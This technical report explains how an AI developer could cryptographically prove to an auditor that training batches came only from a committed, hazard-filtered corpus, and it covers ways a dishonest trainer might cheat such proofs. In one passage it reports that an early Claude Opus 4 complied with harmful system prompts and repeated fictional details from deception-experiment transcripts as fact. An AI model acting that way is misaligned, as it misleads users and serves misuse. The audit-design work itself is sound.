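# Proving that training batches were drawn only from a committed, filtered corpus

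## What has to be proved, and the ideas it rests on

Developers of language models filter pretraining data as a safety measure. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long run over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text describes how to make pathogens more dangerous or how to obtain weapons, and developers remove it beforehand in the hope that the model never learns it. Most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), and Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

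For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compiled a list of terms from texts on hazardous biology. The strictest version of their filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge over up to 10,000 further training steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

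All of this depends on the removed documents having stayed out of training. O'Brien and colleagues published their data and models, so sceptics can examine them. Commercial developers seldom allow that. In *Apertus*, the technical report on a fully open Swiss model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain that companies which release a model's weights often disclose little about its training data beyond the token count. Outsiders then have to trust the company's own account of what it trained on.

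In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for the general problem, a procedure by which a developer convinces an outside auditor that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The auditor could in principle repeat the whole training run and compare the weights. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely did this would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined, and that hardware noise would keep even an honest rerun from producing exactly the same weights.

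Cryptography can address one part of the problem with much less computation. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the filtered corpus before training, records what the training program reads, and proves that every item in the record belongs to the fingerprinted corpus. This proof covers the data supplied to training but not the training computation itself. It is much less obvious than it sounds that such a proof gives an outsider good reason to believe the hazardous documents never reached training.

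### From documents to weight updates

A training sequence is a fixed-length series of tokens that the model receives as one example. To make these sequences, a developer cleans the text, converts it into tokens and arranges the tokens in sequences (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *The Life of a Token*). Developers often pack several documents into one sequence. In the language-model runs of *Modular TTT* (2026), for example, the program joins all documents into one stream and cuts it every 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so one sequence can hold the end of one document and the start of another.

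The data loader is the part of the training program that chooses the next sequences, fetches them from storage and sends them to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. A batch is the set of sequences used for one update to the model's weights. For each batch, the accelerators run the model to predict every next token, measure the error, and compute a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would change the error. The optimiser, a rule for updating the weights, then uses the gradient to change every weight slightly. Each such round is called a training step.

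A batch is usually split across many chips, and sometimes into several portions, before the weights change. The larger runs in *Modular TTT* use 16 devices, with 8 sequences per device and 2 portions per update, so each update draws on 16 × 8 × 2 = 256 sequences. At 4,096 tokens per sequence and 100,000 steps, a run totals 104.9 billion tokens. An accurate account of a step has to list all 256 sequences, though each device handles only 8 at a time.

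### Hashes, commitments, trees and short proofs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing one comma in the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The hash of a file therefore works as its fingerprint.

A commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later, or never. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names two properties a commitment needs. Binding means that the committer cannot open the commitment to a different value, so a developer cannot swap the corpus later. Hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the value, which keeps the corpus confidential. A bare hash is binding but hides poorly, because anyone who suspects that a particular web page is in the corpus can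 hash the page and compare. Mixing a secret random string into the input prevents this.

Merkle trees extend this to long lists. The committer hashes each item to make the leaves, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, the root. To show that an item is in the list, the committer provides the item and the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the published root. This takes three neighbouring hashes for a list of eight items and thirty for a list of a billion. There are several ways to build such a tree over a text corpus, and the choice matters later in this report.

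*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) was an early use of Merkle trees on training data. In this scheme, a government agency endorses a commitment to both a model's weights and its training set. A copyright holder can later ask the developer to prove that a given work is, or is not, in the set. The scheme made no errors in a test on a set of 50,000 images. However, the tree can only prove what is in the committed set. A separate proof about the training computation connects that set to the model, and the agency checks this proof before endorsing the commitment.

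Checking a billion paths one by one would be tedious, and it would show the auditor every item. Succinct proofs get round the tedium. A prover carries out a long computation and produces a short certificate that it came out as stated, and checking the certificate typically costs far less than redoing the work, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain. Balan and colleagues give the standard properties:

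- completeness: an honest prover can convince an honest checker of any true statement;
- soundness: no prover can convince an honest checker of a false one;
- zero knowledge: the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Many practical systems are sound only against a prover with limited computing power, so cryptographers call them arguments instead of proofs. That weaker guarantee is enough here. Succinctness, which saves the auditor time by keeping the proof short, is a separate property from zero knowledge, which protects the developer's secrets. Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often call proofs zero-knowledge when they are only succinct. A developer who trusts the auditor might do without zero knowledge.

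Soundness applies only to the exact statement that the prover chose to prove. For example, a sound proof that every hash on a list occurs in a certain tree does not show where the list came from.

### The claim and its five premises

The trainer is the party making the claim, and the auditor is the party checking it. Cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier. The retained corpus is the set of documents left after filtering, in the exact form the trainer commits to, and the excluded documents are those the filter removed. Before training, the trainer publishes the corpus root, which is the root of a Merkle tree over the retained corpus. The batch record is the trainer's step-by-step list of commitments to the training sequences it claims to have used.

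Write b(t,i) for the entry of the batch record at step t and position i within the batch. The membership claim is then:

*For every step t and every position i, the entry b(t,i) is a leaf under the corpus root.*

A data-loader proof is a proof of this sentence, and it leaves gradients out entirely.

The trainer must prove that the recorded data came only from the committed corpus, and never has to prove directly that a given excluded document is absent. Committing to a list of what the trainer may use avoids two problems with checking for excluded documents. Someone asking whether a document is missing from a committed set, as copyright holders do in Sun and Zhang's work, must already have the document, which is awkward when it is a recipe for a pathogen. An exact query would also miss a lightly reformatted copy, because the copy hashes differently.

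Getting from the membership claim to the conclusion that no excluded document reached training takes five premises:

1. The corpus root commits to the filtered data and to nothing else.
2. Every entry in the batch record is a leaf under the corpus root.
3. The recorded entries are what the accelerators consumed.
4. The accelerators consumed nothing else.
5. The released weights are the result.

These claims together establish the conclusion, and each is necessary. A data-loader proof establishes only the second. The first, that the filter ran correctly and the trainer built the tree over its output, is assumed throughout. An auditor with access to the raw data could test it separately. O'Brien and colleagues' complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, well under 1% of the training computation.

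That leaves the premises about consumption and about the weights. A dishonest trainer could easily write a program with two data loaders, one that writes the batch record from the retained corpus and another that feeds the accelerators from somewhere else. Every entry in the record would be a genuine leaf and the proof would verify, but the model would have been trained on other data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying training runs, assumes that a dishonest trainer controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage.

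A trainer can also train on everything in the record plus additional data. Choi and colleagues call this a data addition attack. Liu and Sharma aim to rule it out as part of establishing confidence that a stated input stream trained the model with no undeclared updates. The extra training could come between recorded steps, after the last one, or before the first if the run started from weights already trained on other text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 500 billion tokens, then on a final 50 billion from a different mixture of data with its own filtering. A batch record that stopped after the first 500 billion would have missed that final phase.

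Skipping recorded data, which Choi and colleagues call data subtraction, is harmless by itself here because it doesn't expose the model to any excluded documents. But it can hide added data, because the amount of training still matches the record if the trainer drops as many sequences as it adds.

The simplest way to cheat on the weights is to release a different model from the one that the record describes. Choi and colleagues study a subtler version, in which a dishonest trainer reports the early checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of one run and the late checkpoints of another as a single run. The second run may have trained on data that doesn't appear in the report before the point where the two join.

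### A run of frontier size

Overhead and guarantees are easier to judge with specific numbers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the Apertus models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs. Their filters removed toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. The stated targets did not include hazardous biology, but filtering it would require the same bookkeeping.

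The running example takes that figure of 15 trillion tokens and assumes training sequences of 8,192 tokens and batches of 2,048 sequences. Fifteen trillion tokens make about 1.83 billion sequences, which fill about 894,000 steps of 16.8 million tokens each. The batch record therefore has about 1.83 billion entries, with t running from 1 to about 894,000 and i from 1 to 2,048.

In the example, the model reads each sequence once, so an honest batch record contains every leaf of the tree exactly once, in some order. Real runs can repeat some sequences. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out part of their corpus, then trained their models for slightly more than one pass over the rest to match the token count of the unfiltered baseline, so some leaves must have appeared twice.

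The experimental results may also not hold at this scale. Choi and colleagues tested their methods mainly on a model of 124 million parameters trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps. That is about 1,700 times fewer tokens than in this example.

### Who the auditor is facing

How much the unproved premises matter depends on the trainer. A careless trainer makes mistakes with data but does not try to deceive anyone. Large companies make such mistakes, and Anthropic disclosed two in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, which it considers part of the reason early versions of the model complied with such prompts. The pretraining data had also included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behaviour, without the text explaining that the setting was fictional,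 and the model sometimes repeated details of the fiction as fact. A membership proof would have caught the transcripts only if Anthropic had already left them out of the committed corpus and the data loader had then read an older copy. Reading an outdated copy is a common accident, and with a careless trainer the auditor can usually assume that the batch record is at least an honest log.

Other trainers will hide forbidden data, but only when they are unlikely to be caught. Choi and colleagues call such a trainer a "covert adversary", a term borrowed from cryptography. An imperfect check can be very useful against a covert adversary if it has a fair chance of catching the trainer and being caught would do the trainer serious harm.

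The hardest case is a trainer determined to deceive, who will spend heavily, forge records and accept a real risk of discovery. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, uses a roughly similar gradation. Audits at the second level can detect negligence but assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. The third level should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the auditors have a good account of the company's computing. Only the fourth is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a well-resourced company and detect even fairly small hidden runs. The paper judged that, at the start of 2026, the third level was very difficult to reach and the fourth was infeasible.

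## Committing to the retained corpus

Before training begins, the trainer must reduce the filter's output to a 32-byte corpus root. The hashing is routine, but choosing what to put in each leaf is harder because that choice determines how much the trainer must prove about every batch and which questions an auditor can later ask about the corpus.

### Building the tree and opening a leaf

For a corpus of eight items, m1 to m8, and a hash function H, the trainer hashes each item together with the tag "leaf" and its position in the list, so L3 = H(leaf, 3, m3). Every hash higher up the tree uses the tag "node" instead. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for evaluating datasets that are for sale, defines its trees this way.

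Suppose an auditor wants evidence that m3 is in the corpus. The trainer sends m3 and three sibling hashes: L4, the node N12 above the first two leaves, and the node N5678 above the last four. The auditor computes:

- L3 = H(leaf, 3, m3)
- N34 = H(node, L3, L4)
- N1234 = H(node, N12, N34)
- root = H(node, N1234, N5678)

If the last value equals the published corpus root, m3 is the third item. To pass off a different item as the third, the trainer would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path.

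Without the tags, a trainer could "prove" the membership of an item that never went in. A node is the hash of two child hashes joined together, and the trainer could present those joined hashes as a leaf. The item would be gibberish, but the tags are worth including because they add almost no overhead. The position number fixes the order of the list. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee replays parts of a training job, also hashes the position into each leaf.

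The running example has about 1.83 billion training sequences. A tree over them has 31 levels, so each opening needs 31 sibling hashes, or 992 bytes. The whole tree is about 117 GB, compared with 60 TB for the tokens themselves at four bytes each.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds a tree over documents and claims that the root binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used", but a trainer with two data loaders could still train on a different dataset.

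### What a leaf should hold

A leaf can hold a raw document, a tokenised document or a packed training sequence.

If the leaves hold raw documents, a human auditor can read them and rerun the filter. But the accelerators process tokens, not raw text, so the trainer would also have to prove that it tokenised every document correctly. Storing tokenised documents in the leaves avoids the need for this proof. The auditor can still turn the tokens back into text if the trainer also commits to the tokeniser's vocabulary, which maps token numbers to text.

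Documents rarely line up with training sequences, though. NVIDIA's *datasets package*, the documentation for the data loader in the training library Megatron-LM, gives an example with five documents, numbered 5 to 9, and sequences of 1,024 tokens. The loader shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences. One sequence contains the last 1,000 tokens of document 5 (1,300 tokens long) followed by the first 24 tokens of document 8 (1,536 tokens long).

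Suppose the leaves are tokenised documents and the trainer wants to prove that this sequence comes from the corpus. Opening the two leaves means hashing both documents in full, which is 2,836 tokens for a sequence of 1,024. The trainer must then show that tokens 1 to 1,000 of the sequence equal tokens 301 to 1,300 of document 5, and that the remaining 24 equal the start of document 8. The previous sequence is arranged differently, with three whole documents and the first 300 tokens of document 5. The proof must handle every such arrangement, for every entry in the batch record.

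The proof also has to enforce the packing rule. If the trainer only had to show that each span occurs in some committed document, a dishonest trainer could assemble any text, including an excluded document, from one-token spans. So the proof must require every document in a sequence to be whole, except where the loader's cut falls at the start or end of the sequence.

A rolling hash makes spans easier to handle. It treats a run of tokens x1, …, xn as the digits of a number in base r and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime p:

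F(x) = x1·r^(n−1) + x2·r^(n−2) + … + xn (mod p)

Joining a run u to a run v gives F(uv) = r^|v|·F(u) + F(v), where |v| is the length of v. The trainer can therefore compute the value for a packed sequence from the values for its spans, without processing the tokens again. But anyone who knows r in advance can easily construct two texts with the same value. Liu and Sharma pair a rolling hash with a secure one in the data commitments of their training transcript, so that a verifier can check any fragment of the data.

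The alternative is to pack first and commit afterwards. The trainer writes out the training sequences before the run and makes each one a leaf. Every batch entry is then a leaf under the corpus root, so the membership claim applies as written and batch proofs don't have to handle spans.

A packing proof handles the spans and shows that the sequences contain the retained documents and nothing else. The trainer produces it once, however many times the model reads each sequence. When the sequences are made by simply joining documents and cutting the resulting stream, the proof relies mainly on the rolling hash. The trainer commits to a tree of documents and a tree of sequences before the auditor picks r at random. Computing F over the stream document by document must give the same value as computing it sequence by sequence. Two different streams of n tokens give the same value for at most n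 − 1 choices of r. With n at 15 trillion and p near 2^128, a cheating trainer passes this check with a probability of about one in 2^84.

Other packing methods need different proofs. *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to another open training library, OLMo-core, describes methods that fit whole documents into sequences with as little padding as possible, give each document its own padded sequence, or interleave chunks of different documents. An auditor with access to the data can rerun the packing program and compare roots instead of using a cryptographic proof. This takes a lot of reading from disk but no accelerators.

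Without a packing proof or a rerun, nothing proves that the sequences a model trains on came from the filtered documents. The protocol in Sharma's master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), has a similar gap. It commits to the training data once by column, to check the gradient computation, and once by row, to check where each record came from, but it doesn't prove that the two commitments hold the same data. Sharma ranks closing this gap as the most urgent future work.

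### Changes made while loading

Packed sequences on disk may differ from what the accelerators receive. In Megatron-LM, the tokenised documents and a file listing their lengths and locations must exist before training. The cuts between sequences are not yet on disk, and the loader computes them from the sequence length, the number of sequences required and a random seed. When the run needs several passes over the data, the loader shuffles all the passes together, so each document has different neighbours each time. In NVIDIA's example, two copies of document 8 end up next to each other.

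A trainer who wants sequence leaves therefore has to fix these three settings before building the tree. Lengthening the run enough to need another pass over the data could change nearly all the sequences. Megatron-LM has a tool that computes the cuts ahead of time. Its purpose is to keep GPUs from idling at startup, but it would work here too.

Other changes happen even later. NVIDIA's *nanogpt dataset* describes a loader with an option to start every slice at the beginning of a document, so the offsets depend on a search during loading. NVIDIA's *core.datasets.gpt_dataset* lists options that hide one document from another within a sequence, restart the position numbering, or leave end-of-document tokens out of the error calculation. These options affect what the model attends to and learns from, but they cannot add new text, so they don't matter for a claim about excluded documents. Anyone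 recomputing the weight update does need them. Another option, on by default, draws one extra token per sequence so that inputs and prediction targets both have full length. With it, leaves in the running example would hold 8,193 tokens.

Fill-in-the-middle training causes more trouble. It teaches a model to fill gaps by moving the middle of a text to the end and separating the parts with special marker tokens. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022), the document-level version cuts a document at two random characters and tokenises the three parts separately. Cutting through a word produces tokens that do not occur in the stored document. The context-level version rearranges the text after packing, then trims the result to length.

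The context-level version did consistently better on infilling tests, and the researchers used it in all their main runs. Transforming up to 90% of the data did no noticeable harm to ordinary text prediction. Developers therefore have good reason to use fill-in-the-middle heavily, and to use the context-level version, which is applied after the point where a trainer would naturally commit. NVIDIA's *bridge.data.datasets.fim_dataset* describes a loader that works this way, rearranging each sequence after fetching it and dropping surplus tokens. Megatron-LM's tool for preparing the cuts in advance does not support fill-in-the-middle data.

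One remedy is for the trainer to run the whole loading procedure beforehand, write out the sequences exactly as the accelerators will receive them, and commit to those. In the running example, a single pass takes 60 TB. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe 81 TB of saved weights as modest compared with the storage that frontier clusters already have, so space is probably not an obstacle. If the run makes several passes with fresh random cuts, each pass needs its own copy and its own leaves. Some loaders already expect files in nearly this form. For example, one in the Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.data.dataset* reads sequences packed in advance and only adds a mask at document boundaries.

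The other remedy is to derive every random choice from a committed seed. The trainer publishes a hash of the seed and the loading code along with the corpus root, and every sequence then follows from the stored documents. In the design proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a private training specification fixes the batch size, the shuffling seed, a master random seed and a register of every random component. The trainer publishes one hash covering the specification, the data and the starting weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) likewise publish a hash of a manifest that includes the preprocessing code and the sampling rules. If the sampling seed is public, the verifier can work out which examples belong in each batch.

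Committing to a seed instead of the transformed sequences saves storage, but the trainer then has to prove that it transformed every sequence correctly. For document-level fill-in-the-middle, it also has to prove that it ran the tokeniser correctly. Storing the transformed sequences looks like the better choice for a data-loader proof, since every batch entry stays a plain leaf.

Seeds also matter for loaders that don't change the stored sequences. MosaicML Streaming, a third widely used loader, reads samples from prepared files, but the user sets the shuffling algorithm, the seed, and the sampling and batching methods when starting the run (MosaicML, *Source code for streaming.base.dataset*). These settings determine the order in which the model reads the leaves, and the batch record has to capture that order separately.

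### Salted and unsalted leaves

A salted leaf includes a random string that makes the commitment hiding. Under the standard definition in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the leaf would be H(leaf, i, ρi, mi), where ρi is a fresh random string for each leaf. Akgül and colleagues omit the salt and hash the example, its label and its metadata.

Unsalted leaves leak information when the trainer publishes the list of leaf hashes, and a little with every opening. In the eight-leaf tree, opening m3 gives the auditor L4, and anyone who sees L4 can test a guess at m4 by hashing it and comparing. The root alone reveals nothing useful unless someone can guess the whole corpus.

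Some auditors would want that ability. With unsalted document leaves and a published list, a biosecurity agency could test whether a dangerous text is in the corpus without showing the text to the trainer or asking for cooperation. A copyright holder could do the same. (If the leaves include position numbers, the tester has to hash the document once for each possible position, so a trainer who wants testable leaves should omit them.)

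But anyone else can read the list too. A competitor could hash public web pages and learn which ones the developer kept. More seriously, the pages from a public crawl that are missing from the list include those the hazard filter removed. The list would therefore be a guide to hazardous pages, though a very rough one, because developers also drop pages for low quality and duplication.

A compromise is to mix one secret key into every document leaf in place of the separate random values. The trainer gives the key to the auditor, who can then test any document against the list, while outsiders can't. The trainer should publish a commitment to the key along with the root. Otherwise it could give the auditor a false key, which would make every test come out negative. If the key leaks, outsiders can test documents against all the leaves.

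Sequence leaves are much less useful for this kind of test. Someone who holds a document doesn't know which other documents share its sequences or where the cuts fall. The test is practical mainly for long documents, because a run of at least 16,383 tokens must contain a complete sequence of 8,192, so the tester could hash every possible window and look for a match. A trainer can get the benefits of both kinds of leaf by keeping a keyed tree of documents for questions about content and a salted tree of sequences for the batch proofs, and linking the two with the packing proof.

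### Adding data during a run

Developers sometimes change the data partway through training, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The trainer can handle this by publishing a series of roots. Each entry in the batch record for step t must then be a leaf under a root published before step t.

The root must be fixed before training begins, because a trainer who could backdate it could train on a document first and add it to the corpus afterwards. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), on tampering with audio training data, suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, such as the public logs that record website certificates. In its design, the training software also checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. This check would keep a data loader from accidentally reading an outdated copy of the corpus.

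The trainer can make small additions without rebuilding the whole tree. If it adds eight leaves to the eight-leaf tree, the new root is H(node, old root, N9–16), where N9–16 is the node above the new leaves. An auditor who has both roots needs only N9–16 to confirm that the new tree contains the old corpus unchanged. This suits datasets that grow continually, such as the hospital records used as an example in *ZKPROV* (2025), a scheme for proving where a model's data came from.

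If a document turns out to be hazardous, a new root can leave it out, but earlier training steps still used the old root. The record then accurately shows that the model may have trained on the document.

### Proving that a document is absent

An auditor may want proof that the corpus does not contain a particular document. With an ordinary tree, the trainer would have to open every leaf to prove this. Sorting the leaves by hash value avoids this. Suppose the eight document hashes in order are 04, 1B, 37, 52, 6E, 90, B3 and E8, and the auditor's document hashes to 45. The trainer opens the third and fourth leaves, 37 and 52. If the list is in order, 45 would have to lie between them, but they are adjacent, so the document is not in the corpus. The trainer also has to prove once that the whole list is in order, because otherwise it could hide 45 somewhere else.

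Absence proofs can be small. In Sun and Zhang's test on 50,000 images with SHA-256 hashing, a proof that 1,000 images were all absent took 7,163 hash values and 53 milliseconds to check. Proving that 1,000 images were all present took 246,158 hash values and about 17 seconds.

If the hashes use random salts, the auditor can't work out where a document would fall in the sorted list. Hashing with the secret key described above avoids this, since the same document always gets the same hash. Sharma uses a stronger construction called a zero-knowledge set, in which a short proof shows that an item is present or absent and reveals nothing else about the set. Each item requires 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, whatever the size of the dataset.

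These methods can only compare exact bytes, which *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) names as a key drawback of using cryptography to disclose training data. *CMASS* (2026) found two large groups of duplicates in the web corpus ClimbMix that had the same visible text but differed from each other by one byte of whitespace. An absence proof for one version would succeed even if the corpus held thousands of copies of the other.

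Normalising the text before hashing, for example by collapsing spaces, catches the easiest cases but not paraphrases. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) points out that a developer accused of using a protected text could have reworded it before training. A dishonest trainer could do the same with a hazardous document.

A better definition of membership would count close variants. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues for this because a model that trained on a near-copy has seen the content. It defines a sequence as a member if some training sequence of the same length lies within a set distance of it. Sorted trees can't prove absence in that sense, because hashing scatters similar texts across the whole range, so a document's neighbours in the tree are not the texts most similar to it. The trainer would have to show that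 the text at every leaf is far enough from the document.

### Near-copies of excluded documents

Exact copies of excluded documents aren't much of a worry, because a filter that judges each document by its content alone will drop them too. It may still keep near-copies. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* dropped a document only if it contained at least two listed terms, so it would keep an excerpt that contained only one.

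Near-copies are common on the web. Researchers usually find them by breaking each document into short overlapping runs of words and comparing the sets. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined, and a typical rule treats documents as duplicates if they score 0.8 or more. To avoid comparing every pair, researchers use MinHash, which estimates the score from short signatures.

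Duplicate rates vary widely between corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, removed 66% of its web documents as exact duplicates, leaving 12.7 billion. Two further stages, for near-duplicates and repeated boilerplate, cut this by about 24%, to 9.7 billion. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) dropped 10.6% of about a million Somali documents at the 0.8 threshold. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) ran one procedure on two collections from the same crawler and removed 22.4% of the Armenian one but only 0.9% of the Russian one. Rates also vary with document length. According to *CMASS*, 19.68% of ClimbMix documents under 32 tokens had an exact duplicate, compared with 0.32% of those over 16,384 tokens.

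Deduplication leaves some near-copies behind. The Olmo 3 team split the documents into 32 groups and looked for near-duplicates within each group, so that stage would miss any pair split between groups. Partial copies are harder to catch. If a page reproduces half of another document and nothing else, the two have a similarity score of about 0.5, well below the usual threshold for removal. Deduplication removed only 0.225% of the bytes in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, but about 6% of a sample of 2,944 remaining documents were at least half contained in the training portion. That corpus comes from libraries and archives, so the figure for web text could be quite different.

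These figures cover whole corpora, and hazardous documents may have more or fewer near-copies than average. But each additional copy is another one the filter could miss. If a filter misses each copy 5% of the time and there are ten copies, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This assumes the misses are independent, which probably overstates the risk, because a filter tends to classify similar texts the same way.

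Trainers can reduce the problem before building the tree. They can deduplicate first, so that the filter has fewer copies to judge, and then search the retained corpus for anything that shares long passages with an excluded document. The search should measure how much of the excluded document a retained one contains, since the Jaccard score misses excerpts. An auditor with access to both sets could repeat the search. Publishing the excluded documents' signatures would let outsiders check too, but it would be a bad idea because anyone could use them to recognise hazardous pages.

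## Recording the batches and fixing their order

Once the corpus root is public, the trainer can start training and recording its batches. The simplest entry for each sequence is its leaf hash, copied from the tree. In the running example, with 2,048 entries per step, these hashes take 64 KB per step and about 59 GB for the whole run. Recording each leaf's position in the tree instead takes about 7 GB and identifies the sequences just as precisely, because the root already fixes which leaf sits at each position.

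The trainer can avoid publishing all of this by building a small Merkle tree over each step's 2,048 entries and publishing only its root, the batch root. The batch roots for all 894,000 steps total about 29 MB, and the trainer can open individual entries when the auditor asks for them. If the trainer adds data during the run, each step's record must also include the corpus root that applies.

Liu and Sharma record much more at each step, including fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's internal state before and after the update. They store a secure hash of the batch, which is all a data-loader proof needs, and also the rolling hash of every window of a fixed length. With short windows, that is nearly one eight-byte value per token, or about 120 TB in the running example, twice the size of the corpus. Anyone with the record could also use it to test whether a guessed passage was in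 a batch.

The training program should compute the record's entries from the sequences it is about to send to the accelerators. If it computed them from the configuration file, the record would show what the loader was supposed to read and would miss any loader faults.

### Chaining the steps

A hash chain stops the trainer from editing the record later. Write r(t) for the batch root at step t. The chain starts from a hash of the corpus root and the training settings, c(0), and each step adds a link:

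c(t) = H(step, t, r(t), c(t−1))

If the trainer later replaces the batch at step 500, r(500) changes, which changes c(500) and every link after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later link can see the mismatch.

The chain fixes the order of the batches only if someone other than the trainer has a copy. Recomputing all 894,000 links takes about a second on an ordinary computer, so a trainer that published nothing until the end could rewrite the whole history. The trainer should therefore publish links during the run, for example in an append-only log, which can also hold the corpus root. If it posts one link every 1,000 steps, it can rewrite at most the last 1,000 steps, and the posted links total less than 30 KB. The links must also be public before the auditor picks random steps to examine, because a trainer that knew the choice in advance could run only those steps honestly. Liu and Sharma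 stream every record to the verifier during training, partly because their records are too large to keep on the training machines.

Their system also signs each record with a one-time key and hashes that key to derive the next, so someone who steals the current key can't forge earlier records. A trainer that holds the keys itself could save the old ones, so Liu and Sharma keep the keys inside an obfuscated program and assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter it. Frequent publication gives similar protection against later edits without that assumption.

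The chain protects the record only after publication. If an entry was false when the trainer wrote it, the chain preserves the false entry.

### Membership by construction

A trainer can avoid proving membership entry by entry if it reads the corpus in an order that anyone can recompute. A pseudorandom permutation uses a short seed to shuffle a list into an order that looks random but is always the same for that seed. Suppose a seed gives the order 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4 for the eight-leaf tree. With two sequences per batch, step 1 reads leaves 5 and 2, step 2 reads leaves 8 and 1, and step 3 reads leaves 7 and 3.

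In the running example, write π for the permutation of the 1.83 billion leaf positions. The rule is:

*Entry i of step t is the leaf at position π((t − 1) × 2,048 + i).*

Every output of π is the position of a leaf, so every entry that follows the rule is in the corpus. The auditor only recomputes the positions and compares them with the record, without needing any Merkle openings. The complete order fits in about 7 GB of memory. Some permutations, built from ciphers, let the auditor compute one position without computing the others.

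The rule can be any fixed procedure that outputs only leaf positions and that the auditor can repeat, so it does not have to be a perfect shuffle. Many loaders shuffle large files and then shuffle sequences within a memory buffer, because reading single sequences from all over a disk is slow. Choi and colleagues note that the permutation can also repeat data over several passes or follow a randomised curriculum, in which the mix of data changes during training.

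In principle the seed now determines the whole record, so the record is redundant. The remaining uncertainty is whether the accelerators received the sequences that the rule assigned to them. The auditor can test this for each part of the run. Choi and colleagues rely on the fact that a model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well. The auditor samples sequences that the rule assigns to the stretch of training just before a checkpoint, and counts how many the model improved on by more than it did on the median sequence in the corpus. If the order were wrong, about half would pass this test, and the chance of 70 or more out of 100 passing would be about one in 25,000.

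This test can show whether a sequence was in the right stretch, but not whether it was in the right batch. It needs at least two checkpoints per pass over the data.

### Where the seed comes from

A trainer that chooses the seed freely can try many seeds and keep the order it likes best. Choi and colleagues tie the seed to the data instead. Their trainer hashes each data point, joins the hashes, appends a 32-bit number r of its own choosing and hashes the result:

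s = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

The number r lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data in different orders. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, and the new order bears no visible relation to the old one. An auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes alone, without the documents. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree, so the trainer has to reveal only the data the auditor needs. If the corpus root is already published, the rule becomes s = H(seed, corpus root, r).

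The rule defends against a trainer that finishes a run and then presents a different corpus as the one that produced the weights. To do this, the trainer would have to construct documents whose gradients push the weights in the required direction at particular steps. But the order depends on the finished corpus, so while writing the documents the trainer doesn't know at which step the model will train on them or what the weights will be by then. The same seed can generate the starting weights, so that the trainer can't choose those to its advantage either. The trainer can also hold back the last sequences in the permutation as a validation set, and the auditor can confirm that the seed selected them.

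The rule does not prevent data addition. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer could prepare two datasets, each with a valid order, and alternate between their batches while reporting only one.

The trainer also keeps some control over the order. With 32 bits it can try about 4.3 billion seeds. The chance that a particular leaf falls in the first batch is one in 894,000, so the trainer could easily find a seed that puts it there. For two particular leaves the chance is about one in 800 billion, so trying every value of r would succeed only about 0.5% of the time. But before it publishes the root, the trainer can generate more orders by making trivial changes to the corpus, and each change to a leaf requires recomputing only 31 hashes higher up the tree. It could therefore place a few documents where it wanted them. It could not feasibly arrange the whole corpus this way, because each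 further leaf multiplies the number of attempts by hundreds of thousands.

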